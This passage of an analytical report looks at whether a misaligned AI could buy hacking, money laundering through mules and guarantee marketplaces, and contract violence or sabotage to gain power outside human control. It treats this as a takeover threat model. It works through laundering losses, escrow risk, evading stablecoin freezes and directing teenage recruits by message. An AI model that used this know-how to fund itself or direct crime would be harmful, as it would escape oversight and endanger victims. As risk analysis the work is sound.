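The strongest AI models of 2026 are quite good at finding flaws in software and using them to break into computer systems, which until recently took an experienced person. The ransomware itself is even easier to get. Code from Conti and LockBit has leaked, DragonForce builds its products from both, and Europol reports that criminals use AI tools to assemble new versions from such code. A capable misaligned AI would therefore have little need to rent hacking skills.

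An AI that can hack might do better to sell that skill than to buy it. Ransomware operators compete for affiliates who can get into valuable networks, and a model that could do so reliably would be more like LockBit's few big earners than the 65 affiliates who made nothing. Its identity might not matter much, because criminals who don't ask whether they are working for a foreign state probably wouldn't ask whether they are dealing with software. Europol notes that governments already use criminal hackers for sabotage and spying, sometimes without the hackers' knowledge, and that in this market such clients are just "customers among other customers".

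Competition could make this less profitable. Chainalysis has warned that AI and large collections of stolen passwords are turning network access into a mass product, and prices have already dropped. If many attackers have equally good AI, the same companies will face more attacks. Ransom payments did not keep up with the number of attacks in 2025. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

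An AI that did the technical work itself would also leave fewer records with suppliers. Police seized LockBit's records on its customers in 2024, and a hacker took another set in 2025 that included customers' passwords in readable form. Europol finds closed groups harder to identify because they buy less from others and so leave fewer traces in the data that investigators seize. Several copies of one model could work together much like a closed group, without needing years to build trust.

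But even the best hacker needs servers, phone numbers, online accounts and a way to spend the money. Money mules and the markets that serve them provide the last of these. Some criminal networks now run their own servers instead of renting them, and an AI that did the same would need a person to buy and install the machines. Phone numbers also depend on physical work. To create online accounts in bulk, criminals use SIM farms, which are rooms full of devices that each hold hundreds of SIM cards. People travel to countries with loose registration rules, buy the cards and carry them to the devices.

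In October 2025, police from Austria, Estonia, Finland and Latvia arrested a group of Latvians who had run a SIM farm as a service. The farm had about 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards, with numbers registered to people from more than 80 countries. Customers had used it to create more than 49 million online accounts. Hacking skill could not replace the physical work of putting the cards into the machines, and anyone buying those accounts, human or AI, depended on seven people whom the police could find.

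## Money mules and the markets that guarantee criminal deals

An AI could hold cryptocurrency without anyone's help, because a wallet is essentially a secret key, and whoever has the key can send the money. But landlords and builders usually want a bank transfer, and banks must do know-your-customer (identity) checks before opening an account. Most large exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, must do these checks too. Withdrawing cash also requires a person to collect it.

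Criminals' own software also has identity checks. Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language criminal market, launched a payment app that lets users send and receive digital dollars without identifying themselves. According to TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, users still need a government identity document for the app's exchange feature.

An anonymous buyer can avoid some identity checks by paying workers in cryptocurrency. The workers have to exchange it in their own names, so the check in effect passes to them. Identity checks are hardest to avoid for large, ordinary purchases, such as the property for the "AI headquarters" that Karnofsky imagined.

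### Recruiters, mules and controllers

A money mule is a person whose account or identity is used to move criminal money. A recruiter finds the mules, often through advertisements, and a controller tells them where to send the money, though one person may do both jobs. The controller wants the money to pass through several accounts before it is spent, each in the name of someone who knows little about the other mules.

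Chinese-language laundering networks sell these roles as separate services. A Chainalysis study, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Money Launderers Drive Global Ecosystem Worth $82bn*, describes "running point" brokers who advertise for people willing to rent out a bank account, a digital wallet or an address at an exchange. Other groups, called mule motorcades, pass the money through networks of accounts to hide its origin. Chainalysis's full list, reproduced by Asia Times, has six types of service, including gambling platforms.

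Some mules believe they are processing payments for a real employer. Others suspect a crime and avoid asking, and some, like Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm, know that the work is illegal. A knowing mule is less likely than an unwitting one to call the bank when a transfer looks odd, but is better placed to steal the money, since the controller can't easily report the theft to the police.

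Renting an account does not seem expensive. An offer of $150 per account drew 35 applications on RentAHuman, and the facilitators in the North Korean cases kept at most 14 per cent of the wages. Moving stolen money should cost more, because the victim may report the theft while the money is still in a mule's account.

### What is left of $100,000

These invented figures show how the losses add up. Suppose an AI has $100,000 in cryptocurrency and wants to spend it through a bank. A controller divides it equally among ten mules. Banks freeze two of their accounts, and one mule disappears. The other seven each keep 5 per cent, and the controller takes 10 per cent of what they pass on.

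| Step | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Ten mules receive the money | $0 | $100,000 |
| Banks freeze two accounts | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| One mule disappears | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| Seven mules take their fees | $3,500 | $66,500 |
| The controller takes a fee | $6,650 | $59,850 |

The fees come to $10,150, about a third of the $30,000 lost to freezes and theft. Without those losses, $85,500 would have got through. A low advertised fee is therefore little help if the customer bears the risk of a frozen account.

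A customer might prefer a launderer who promises a fixed sum and bears the losses. With these figures, that launderer would have to charge at least $33,500 to break even, and would have a strong incentive to choose reliable mules. But an anonymous launderer could take the whole $100,000 and vanish, so the customer can rely on the promise only if a third party can make the launderer pay.

### How a guarantee marketplace works

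A guarantee marketplace is an online market, usually on a messaging app, whose operator holds deposits and settles disputes between criminal buyers and sellers. *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* explains how the largest ones work. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, wrote the 2026 commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Thousands of merchants advertise in Chinese-language Telegram groups, and each leaves a deposit from which the operator can compensate cheated customers. Customers pay in USDT, a stablecoin, which is a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. Its issuer, Tether, aims to keep each unit worth one dollar.

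Escrow also protects the merchant, because the operator can confirm that the customer's money has arrived before the work starts. Exploit.in, a Russian-language crime forum, has a similar system, in which people called guarantors hold the buyer's payment and settle disputes. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) found that the forum's moderators close the advertisements of sellers who break the rules and demand a deposit of $500 to $1,500 before reopening them.

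A seller's $1,000 deposit gives the buyer little protection on a $5,000 order paid in advance, because a seller who cheats and loses the deposit is still $4,000 ahead. For large orders, the market's operator has to hold the payment as well.

Most of the customers run online scams, many from compounds in Southeast Asia where criminals hold an estimated 300,000 trafficked workers. Besides laundering money, merchants sell personal data, SIM cards, social media accounts, fake investment websites and deepfake technology. Some have sold tasers and electrified shackles, which compounds use to control their captives. The Washington Times (2026) reports allegations in US court documents that users of one market's channels also discussed procuring people for human trafficking. So buyers have paid for physical coercion through these markets, but mainly where criminal groups already had buildings and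 guards.

### Huione, Tudou and Xinbi

Huione Guarantee opened in 2021 and later changed its name to Haowang Guarantee. It belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that began as a currency exchange. When Haowang Guarantee closed in 2025, many merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee. After Tudou closed, the largest remaining market was Xinbi Guarantee.

| Market | Elliptic's estimate of total transactions | Another estimate | Most recent major event |
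|---|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | $31 billion | none given | Closed in May 2025 |
| Tudou Guarantee | $14.6 billion | $12 billion | Closed in January 2026 |
| Xinbi Guarantee | $24 billion | more than $36 billion | US sanctions and seizures in September 2026 |

*The Tudou Succession*, by the security company Flare, gives the lower figure for Tudou, and Muncaster (2026), *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*, gives the higher one for Xinbi. By any of these estimates, each market was far larger than Silk Road, the pioneering drug market, which handled $216 million.

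Analysts can measure this trade because USDT moves on public blockchains, where anyone can see each transfer. The records show addresses instead of names, so an analyst has to work out which addresses belong to a market, then add up what they received. According to CoinGeek, Chainalysis does this for laundering networks, using machine learning and forensic experts to connect real-world activity to the blockchain. The total will be too low if the analyst misses some addresses, and too high if the same dollars pass through several merchants and are counted each time. FinCEN's *Proposed Amendment to the Definition of Huione Group* (2026) adds that Huione's businesses shared their cryptocurrency systems, so it is hard to tell which of them handled a given payment.

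These choices can change the estimate several times over. Chainalysis estimated that Chinese-language laundering networks processed $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of all the cryptocurrency that criminals laundered, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. TRM Labs put the networks' total above $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*. The two companies probably defined the networks differently. Both sell tracing services, so they have little commercial reason to play down the problem.

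Total transactions are also a poor measure of how much of the money was stolen. US officials attributed about $4 billion of illicit proceeds to Huione Group, according to *FinCEN Designates Cambodia-Based Huione Group a 'Primary Money Laundering Concern'* (2025). That is a small part of the $103 billion in USDT that its payments business handled, though officials could count only what they had traced to a crime. Even Chainalysis's lower figure for the laundering networks is about 20 times what ransomware victims paid that year, so strangers are clearly completing a great many deals.

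### Do the markets come back?

In May 2025 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, declared Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern". Telegram shut down thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels around 13 May, and the market announced that it was closing. In October FinCEN barred US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the group. Foreign institutions use these accounts to make payments through American banks.

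Research on earlier markets gave reason to doubt that the trade would stop. In *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, Soska and Christin (2015) collected data from 35 anonymous marketplaces, most of them selling mainly drugs, and analysed 16 in detail. Using customers' reviews to estimate sales, they found that the trade as a whole recovered from police operations and from thefts by market owners. After the police closed Silk Road in 2013, its rivals took in its buyers and sellers, and a new version opened within about a month. Security Affairs reports that the markets Soska and Christin selected then averaged nearly half a million dollars a day. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* cites arguments that police operations even encourage innovation and give the markets free publicity.

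Events in 2025 fit this pattern, and Elliptic and TRM Labs agree that customers moved to other markets after Huione Guarantee shut down. Huione had prepared for trouble by buying 30 per cent of Tudou the previous December, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). Batycka's *Crypto darknet markets surge on Telegram after Huione Guarantee shutdown* reports that Elliptic soon found rising activity across more than 30 markets. Tudou's users had more than doubled, and its trade matched Huione's. Telegram had banned Xinbi's channels too, but Xinbi opened new ones, and its inflows nearly doubled to $8.9 billion by late 2025, according to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*. TRM Labs also recorded a fall of more than 70 per cent at Tudou, which is hard to reconcile with Elliptic's account unless the fall came later in the year.

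The same thing happened among drug markets on the dark web. In June 2025 police closed Archetyp, which had more than 600,000 users, and two other large markets shut soon afterwards. Europol reports that a new market, BlackOps, opened in July with almost 42,000 listings and had nearly 64,000 by the end of November.

Tudou closed in January 2026 under pressure from Chinese police investigating the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Three rival platforms each claimed to have acquired it, but Flare found no money moving between them. Much of the trade went to Xinbi. A trusted name is valuable in this business, and a newcomer would struggle to tell which claim, if any, was true.

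But the guarantee markets had help from Telegram that the drug markets lacked. Drug markets ran on Tor, which hides where a website is, and took payment in bitcoin, which no company can freeze for everyone. The guarantee markets relied on Telegram and Tether. Telegram could have kept closing Xinbi's new channels, but when asked, it said it had decided to stop prohibiting such markets. It argued that they gave Chinese users a way around limits on moving money abroad. The 2025 recovery is weaker evidence of resilience than it first appears, because the company that had closed the markets let them return.

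Xinbi faced a harder test in September 2026, when the United States sanctioned it, as Britain had done in March, and a court authorised the seizure of its Telegram channels. Investigators also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets with Tether's help, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). Xinbi had more than 4,600 criminal vendors the week before, and its main channel was offline on the day of the announcement. The seized money equalled only about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade, which Elliptic had measured at $35 million a day earlier in the year. Losing the payment system could hurt more. Xinbi told users it would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize, so its merchants would have to accept a different currency. Robinson expected the operators to try to rebuild but thought the sanctions would make that very difficult.

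Huione is also still trying to adapt. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending its ban to H-Pay, which it regards as a successor to Huione's payments business. Robinson counts dozens of similar markets ready to replace Xinbi, and judging by the earlier closures, some of Xinbi's customers will probably use them. A smaller, more scattered trade would still suit a buyer who wanted a few bank accounts, but might not handle large sums as easily.

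### What a stranger can buy

Money can replace a reputation more fully in these markets than it could with LockBit, because a guarantee market can sell a finished service, whereas LockBit sold software that few newcomers could use profitably. An unknown buyer does not need former colleagues to vouch for it, since the merchant's deposit and the operator's escrow cover most of the risk that each side would otherwise take. An AI could compare offers or argue its case in a dispute as well as anyone else.

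It would still have to trust the operator. Of the 35 markets in Soska and Christin's data, 27 had closed. The police had seized seven and six had shut voluntarily, but the owners of the other 14 had apparently run off with the money in escrow. One of those 14 markets, Evolution, disappeared in March 2015 with up to $12 million of its customers' bitcoin, according to Drug Trends' *Drugs & The Internet Issue 5*.

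A single purchase is much less risky than those closures suggest. If a market lasts a year and has an even chance of ending in theft, a buyer whose payment spends one random week in escrow has about a 1 per cent chance of losing it that way, compared with 50 per cent for a merchant who leaves a deposit there all year. The risk to buyers is probably somewhat higher than this, because an operator who plans to steal the money will wait until escrow holds a lot of it. Still, an AI that bought occasionally and kept no balance could treat theft by the operator as a modest extra cost.

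Software can reduce the risk further. Some markets offered payments that needed approval from two of the three parties (buyer, seller and operator), so the operator could not take the money alone. Evolution claimed to have this feature, but it did not work as intended and customers rarely used it. An AI might check such a system more carefully than most buyers do, but the seller would also have to agree to use it.

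Secrecy is harder to buy because a buyer cannot make sure that the operator deletes its records. In June 2026, the US government seized a cloud computing account that hosted internal systems for Huione's subsidiaries, including Huione Guarantee (IRS, *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group*, 2026).

These markets also offer a narrow range of goods because they grew around the needs of scammers. A buyer can find many people selling bank accounts but has much less reason to expect to find a reliable engineer or someone to run a building. An AI would have to use its laundered money to hire them in the legal economy, where suppliers might ask questions and not accept a deposit in place of answers.

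### Where the money can stop

Banks know whose name is on a mule's account and can freeze and report a suspicious transfer, but each bank sees only part of the route. Prosecutors can pursue the people they identify. In New York, for example, they charged two alleged members of a Chinese network with laundering money from investment scams, according to the IRS's *Two members of Chinese money laundering network charged*. Chainalysis counted more than 1,799 active wallets in such networks in 2025, so arrests on that scale leave most of the business intact.

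Exchanges are in a similar position when someone tries to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Launderers have been using them less, which Chainalysis suggests may be because exchanges can freeze funds. Some of the trade has moved to the guarantee markets, which makes the companies that issue the stablecoins more important.

Tether and Circle, the issuers of the stablecoins USDT and USDC, can block any address from moving their coins. Tether's largest freeze, in January 2026, covered $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). A freeze works only if the money is still in the wallet when the issuer blocks it. *StableAML* (2026) reports that offenders respond by passing funds through more wallets and services, which adds to their costs. They can also switch to a currency without such controls, as Xinbi planned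 to do, but then they need suppliers who will accept it.

Having its funds frozen could be more dangerous to an AI than an arrest warrant, because investigators can freeze money without first finding its owner. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) asked a court to confiscate 225,364,961 USDT that investigators had frozen and linked to thefts from more than 430 suspected victims. The defendant in such a case is the money, and anyone who wants it back has to come forward and file a claim. An AI could not do that without a person willing to file in their own name.

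## Paying strangers for violence

Being able to pay through a bank isn't enough to buy every criminal service, and violence is probably the hardest to buy, because the worker risks life in prison and neither side can go to court if the other cheats. Two online markets have promised it. Criminal networks in Europe recruit people to carry out attacks for others, which Europol calls violence-as-a-service, and dozens of people have died. Murder-for-hire sites on the dark web, the best known being Besa Mafia, took customers' money without arranging any killings.

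### Instigators, recruiters, enablers and perpetrators

Violence-as-a-service divides an attack among several people, much as ransomware groups divide a hack. It grew in Sweden and then spread across Europe. In April 2025 Europol set up a taskforce, GRIMM, to deal with it. *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) lists eight member countries, led by Sweden. Iceland, Spain and the United Kingdom joined later.

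The taskforce arrested 193 people in its first six months, according to Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM*. Slashdot's *193 Cybercrims Arrested, Accused of Plotting 'Violence-As-a-Service'* breaks the arrests down by role.

| Role | Part in the attack | Arrests in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Instigator | Orders it and pays for it | 6 |
| Recruiter | Finds someone to carry it out | 84 |
| Enabler | Arranges weapons, transport or payment | 40 |
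| Perpetrator | Carries it out or prepares to | 63 |

These figures depend on whom the taskforce was looking for, so they are a poor guide to how many people work in each role. They may include few instigators because one person can order many attacks, or because instigators are the hardest to reach.

By April 2026 GRIMM had made 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people linked to the trade, according to the Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026). Only 87 of those arrests came in the second six months. In June ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026) put the total at nearly 300, with more than 1,500 people identified. The slower pace could mean that there were fewer attacks or that the easiest suspects were already in custody.

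Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026) reports that in August and September 2026, police arrested five people suspected of directing or recruiting for attacks from abroad. Four were in their twenties and the oldest was 31. One was a 21-year-old Swede in Spain who allegedly trained and armed recruits and whom investigators link to about 20 serious violent offences. Three others were in Morocco, including a suspected leader of the Swedish network Foxtrot, and the fifth was a suspected recruiter in Paris.

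### Why gangs hire teenagers

Young children are valuable to gangs because Swedish prosecutors cannot charge anyone under 15, as Blackburn (2026) explains in *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads*. But this only partly explains why gangs recruit young people, since many recruits are old enough to go to prison. Diamant Salihu, a Swedish journalist who has studied the Foxtrot network for three years, says it looks for younger and younger teenagers because they think less about the consequences and take more risks.

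Money may not be the recruits' main motive. In NTB's Norwegian interview *Når barn dreper for en emoji i sosiale medier* ("When children kill for an emoji on social media"), Salihu describes teenagers who radicalise very quickly and enjoy gaining status online. Europol says gangs groom some recruits and coerce others.

Not everyone in the trade is so young. Police arrested two suspects, aged 26 and 27, in the Netherlands almost five months after an attempted murder in the German town of Tamm in May 2025, according to the technology site Fudzilla. But an anonymous buyer may find teenagers easier to recruit. Workers on Mechanical Turk checked an employer's ratings before doing a job worth a few cents, and an experienced criminal would presumably be at least as careful before agreeing to a murder. A 16-year-old who wants to impress people in a group chat may not ask who is paying or whether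 the buyer has ever paid anyone.

### A killing ordered through four strangers

Foxtrot, the best publicly documented network, dates from 2021 and also smuggles drugs. Sandford (2026), in *Adolescentes recrutados para matar*, the Portuguese version of a BBC investigation, links it to about 35 killings since 2022. Some of its attacks were part of its own disputes over the drug market. Police believe the Iranian government ordered others, which the government denies. The network's leader, Rawa Majid, lives in Tehran.

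In March 2025 Johannes Natland, an 18-year-old Norwegian with a part-time job in a pizza restaurant, flew to England to kill someone, but the plot failed. Nasha Niva's *European countries uncovered a network recruiting teenage killers*, which retells the BBC investigation in English, describes how the order reached him. A teenager he had met in a children's home forwarded an advertisement from a 16-year-old recruiter known as "the General", who had lived in a home for three years. The General put Natland in touch with "Agent 47", a Foxtrot member who bought the plane ticket and sent instructions. Somebody called "1" then took over the logistics.

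*Norwegian teenager found guilty of flying to UK to carry out hit* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a fixer in Britain directed Natland to weapons and cash. Two days after he landed, police arrested him in a Huddersfield hotel with two firearms. He did not yet know whom he was supposed to kill, and detectives have never identified the target.

The police found him because of an unrelated job. The General had hired two other teenagers to murder the 14-year-old son of a Norwegian police officer, and one of them, aged 15, confessed. After arresting the General, the police found messages about Huddersfield on his phone. The 15-year-old may have known nothing about the English plot, but he knew the General, who did. Dividing a scheme among people who know little gives limited protection if one recruiter works on several jobs.

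Natland was also careless. He sent friends pictures of the guns, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Norwegian man convicted of conspiracy to commit murder in UK* (2026). A jury convicted him after a retrial, and in October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 20 years.

### What recruits were promised and what they received

The advertisement offered Natland 270,000 Norwegian kroner, or about $28,600, according to Reuters' *Norwegian teen jailed for 20 years for UK murder plot* (2026). The police and prosecutors put the offer at €25,000, which is nearly the same. He did not receive the money, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

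Lesser attacks cost far less than murder. Williams (2026), in *Foxtrot, the gang that recruits baby killers on TikTok and Instagram*, relays prices from an investigation by NRK, Norway's public broadcaster. Foxtrot offered €28,000 for a murder in Gothenburg, €600 for setting off a bomb and €400 for shooting at a door. The bombing fee is less than half the $1,800 that an advertiser on RentAHuman offered a software engineer to impersonate a job applicant.

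Recruits seldom collect even these amounts. Salihu told the BBC that he knew of no case where Foxtrot had paid an underage killer, though he might not hear of one who was paid and never arrested. The police usually catch the killers before they are paid, and a teenager in custody cannot demand the money. Foxtrot therefore has little reason to help its recruits escape, and may even save money when they are caught.

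An ordinary employer who never paid would soon run out of workers. On RentAHuman, complaints from unpaid workers reached the newspapers within weeks. Foxtrot can keep recruiting because the workers it cheated are in prison and new ones keep arriving who have not heard what happened or do not believe it will happen to them.

### How often the attacks went wrong

The BBC investigation describes four jobs that the General arranged.

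| Place | Recruits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lund, Sweden | One, aged 17 | Killed a man named Ahmed Zamzam |
| Stockholm | Atilla Azimov, 18 | Killed the wrong man |
| Norway | Two, aged 15 and 17 | The 15-year-old confessed and the boy survived |
| Huddersfield, England | Natland, 18 | Police arrested him before the attack |

Two of the four jobs ended in a death, and at most one of the victims was the person the client wanted killed. In February 2025, Azimov killed Murad Abdelkader, a 20-year-old student walking home from a shift at McDonald's, and he received a life sentence. Police caught both killers before they were paid.

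The General is probably not typical, because detectives learn about these jobs through the people they catch. A recruiter whose killers escaped would not appear in such a table. Foxtrot's roughly 35 killings show that the method often ends in someone's death, but nobody has published the number of attempts, so there is no reliable success or arrest rate.

Bystanders die as well. In March 2025 a teenage recruit opened fire on a group of friends leaving a gym in Stockholm and killed 16-year-old Rio Berg. Investigators told his mother he had simply been in the wrong place.

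Hiring adults and paying more does not guarantee a better result. In *Subcontracted violence amongst London's drug gangs*, Warburton (2025) studied police files on a drug gang that planned a series of contract killings and failed. As the crime journalist Daly retells the case, a Turkish gang boss in 2019 offered £150,000, plus five kilograms of drugs on completion, to have three men killed. The broker who took the job passed it to an accomplice, who passed part of it to a drug user with little experience of contract violence. A relative of the broker found two more gunmen in another city, and another person received £10,000 to watch one of the targets.

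Eight people were now involved, counting the boss, and all three targets were still alive. The two gunmen left when they found armed men guarding their target. Police had been reading the gang's messages all along and eventually arrested several of the plotters. The boss, who had moved to Turkey, was apparently not among them.

Such cases are also rare. Daly cites a College of Policing estimate that organised crime accounts for 5 per cent of homicides in England and Wales, which would be about 28 of the 570 recorded in a year, and not all of those are contract killings. There is little research on the people who carry them out. Birmingham City University's *Exposing the British Hitman* had to draw its cases from newspaper reports, which over-represent killers who were caught or did something memorable.

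### Besa Mafia

Unlike Foxtrot, which advertises for killers, Besa Mafia advertised for customers. It presented itself as a marketplace where criminal gangs sold murders, and typically charged between $5,000 and $20,000 in bitcoin, according to VICE's *The alleged scammers behind the most notorious murder for hire site*. Customers named a target and said how and when they wanted the person killed.

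Chris Monteiro, an independent researcher who investigated the site, told the podcast Darknet Diaries that it imitated a real dark-web market and promised mediation so that nobody could be cheated. The mediator did not exist. The Express Tribune's *Besa Mafia* reports that the site's operator, known as Yura, never employed any hitmen.

In 2016 a hacker published the site's records, which covered 250 user accounts, 38 orders for attacks and more than 2,000 messages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hacker leaks data from darknet hitman website* (2016). The journalist Eileen Ormsby read the records and writes in *The Little Texas Hit that Wasn't* that most people only enquired and a few paid tens of thousands of dollars, but nobody got what they had ordered. One of the first customers was a Texan who wanted his ex-wife dead.

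After the leak, Yura and his associates kept reopening the business under new names, including Camorra Hitman, and thousands of orders arrived over the years. They worked hard to seem genuine. Someone who claimed to be an administrator wrote to the blog that published *Besa Mafia hitman for hire site hacked data dumped* (2016), insisting that the market was real. An anonymous editor with a Romanian internet address changed Monteiro's online article on fake hitman sites to say that they were all frauds except Besa Mafia. Some press coverage helped them, such as SiliconANGLE's description of the site as a hitman service connected to the Albanian mafia.

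Romanian police eventually arrested five men they believed were running the scheme. By then about 25 customers had been arrested around the world, according to Monteiro's count in a post by the security company Gridinsoft. If "thousands" of orders means at least 2,000, there was at most one arrest for every 80 orders. Many orders were never paid for, and some customers placed several, so a paying customer's risk of arrest was higher. But most customers seem to have lost only their money.

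The customers were still dangerous. They had each chosen a victim, some had paid, and a customer whose hired killer never arrives may look for another way to kill the victim. Monteiro spent years trying to persuade the authorities to take the threat seriously.

Meduza's *'I'm making this bitch's life hell'* (2019) summarises a BBC investigation of a Russian case in which a hacker, Yaroslav Sumbayev, was accused of ordering the fatal shooting of Yevgenia Shishkina, the detective who was investigating him. If the accusation is true, the case suggests that a person known mainly for online crime can sometimes get a real killing done. But Sumbayev was allegedly a busy criminal with many dealings on the dark web, so the case is weaker evidence that a newcomer with money could do the same.

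### Why money was not enough

Besa Mafia's customers could not tell whether a killer existed before they paid, and could not complain to the police afterwards, so adverse selection should be severe. Police can also exploit an anonymous site, because an officer can easily pose as either a customer or a killer, and some people suspected from the start that Besa Mafia was a trap. Anyone who really could arrange a murder had good reason to avoid a site that dealt with strangers.

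Besa Mafia's low prices might have warned customers, though a low price does not prove that a seller is lying. Foxtrot promised Natland alone more than Besa Mafia's usual maximum, on top of the cost of his flight, guns and handlers. But Foxtrot rarely pays its killers, so its real costs could be well below its advertised fees.

The clearer difference is that Foxtrot already had a recruiter who knew vulnerable teenagers, a man who could arrange travel, and somebody in England with guns, while the Besa Mafia customer had only bitcoin and a target's name. He could not buy what Foxtrot had, because he had no way to find its people and they had no reason to believe him. Even the Turkish gang boss, who had plenty of money and a fearsome reputation, used a broker he had supplied with drugs for years.

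Guarantee marketplaces overcame a similar lack of trust in money laundering, but their method would be hard to apply here. Merchants leave deposits because they expect thousands of profitable deals, and the operator has to settle disputes fairly to keep the merchants. A private customer usually wants only one murder, so the operator of a fake market loses little by cheating. Running a real one would attract far more police attention than selling bank accounts.

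### The power to punish

Criminal networks can also enforce their agreements with threats. The clearest example is Javon Riley, who received £40,000 to act as spotter and getaway driver for a hired gunman. In London in 2024, the gunman shot three men outside a restaurant and seriously injured a nine-year-old girl. Riley, now serving a life sentence, refused to name the man who recruited him because he feared for his own life and his family's, according to the BBC's *How a brutal gangland feud led to the shooting*.

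That silence greatly benefited the person who paid. Riley could expect a threat to be carried out because the gangs involved had been killing each other for two decades. Warburton's study likewise starts from the premise that violence is closely linked to a criminal group's reputation.

The role of fear in Foxtrot's control of its recruits is less certain. Natland told the court that he had planned to shoot himself in the foot because refusing the job would have had repercussions. The jury did not believe that he meant to avoid the killing. *Norwegian teen sentenced to 20 years in prison for plotting murder* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the judge said he had had many chances to get out. Fear of Foxtrot also did not stop the 15-year-old in Norway from telling the police everything.

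An AI would start without any such reputation. It could blackmail a recruit with their own messages, but that threat is useless once the recruit has confessed. Because it has no body, it would need a second recruit willing to carry out a threat of violence, and it would have to control that recruit too.

### Managers whom recruits never met

Some evidence points the other way. Prosecutors say Foxtrot often uses very young people with whom it has no direct link (Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen 'hitman' guilty of UK murder plot*). Natland took orders from two people he knew only by nicknames, and travelled to another country to kill a person nobody had named. Nothing Agent 47 is known to have done for him required the two to meet. Natland would probably have behaved the same way if software had written the messages he received.

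The General was a child in care, with no guns and presumably little money, yet he found people in two countries who were willing to kill. He knew whom to ask and passed them on. Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, told ABC News that AI and the number of young people online had made conditions "heaven for criminal networks". She meant criminals who use AI, but an AI acting for itself could send the same messages to many more teenagers.

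Recruitment may not work entirely between strangers. The Associated Press reports that Foxtrot recruited Natland while he was playing an online game, but in the BBC's more detailed account, the offer reached him through somebody he had lived with. If the BBC is right, an AI that contacted teenagers at random might have much less success. Some organisers elsewhere in the trade probably meet their recruits, since the 21-year-old arrested in Spain allegedly taught young people to use firearms and explosives that he supplied.

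So an unseen manager can direct a recruit if other people have already provided the weapons, the cash and the recruit. It is harder to say whether an outsider could pay a network to do all this.

### Whether an outsider could buy access

An AI could hire Foxtrot only if the network wanted outside customers. British prosecutors say that Foxtrot works for clients, but the only one they name is the Iranian state, which seems to have offered something more valuable than a fee. According to Salihu, Majid could live freely in Tehran only if his network worked for the government. An AI could not offer that kind of refuge. Still, Foxtrot may have private clients who are not publicly known. A rival network called Dalen now also recruits killers online, and competition could make such groups less selective about whom they work for.

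The outsider would also have to find the real network. Its advertisements are meant for recruits, and anyone in a chat can claim to speak for Foxtrot. The seller might turn out to be a police officer or another scammer like Yura, and the outsider would have to pay before a completed attack could show otherwise.

Foxtrot would have the same doubts about the buyer. Its members have to worry more about undercover police now that GRIMM is pursuing them in a dozen countries, and a large payment from an unknown person would not reassure them. An introduction from a trusted criminal would help. An AI might earn one by working for criminals first, perhaps as a hacker or money launderer, but it would then be relying on its reputation as well as its money.

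Even a client with access would be buying an unreliable service. A client who wanted to spread fear might not care much if a recruit shot at the wrong door. An AI that needed to eliminate one particular person would have to accept a high chance of failure, and a failed attack would warn the intended victim and leave the police reading the recruiter's phone.

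## Saboteurs recruited online by foreign states

Arson is easier to buy than murder because the recruit does not need a gun or have to face a victim. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of hiring people through messaging apps to set fires, photograph military sites and deface buildings. Russia denies this. If the governments are right, these services are the closest human equivalent to the AI in Karnofsky's argument, because they are distant buyers with strategic aims whose workers often do not know who is paying them.

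The risk firm Dragonfly found that Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of incidents before 2022 but have carried out fewer than one in ten since 2024 (cited in Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). In between, European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Russia finds their replacements largely on Telegram, which accounts for the vast majority of online recruitment, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2025).

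### The warehouse fire in Leyton

Late on 20 March 2024, two men set fire to two warehouse units at an industrial estate in Leyton, east London. The companies inside sent humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment to Ukraine. The sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) trace the order to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. In 2023, Russia's leadership had taken direct control of Wagner, and Britain had banned it as a terrorist group.

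Wagner's contact in Britain was Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old cocaine dealer from Leicester. In June 2023 he joined a pro-Russian Telegram channel that had 47 other members, and he soon exchanged messages with accounts called Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. Wagner also advertised much more widely, with at least eight notices on Grey Zone, a channel with more than 500,000 subscribers, inviting people in Europe to write to Privet Bot. If only one subscriber in 10,000 had replied, Wagner would have had at least 50 candidates.

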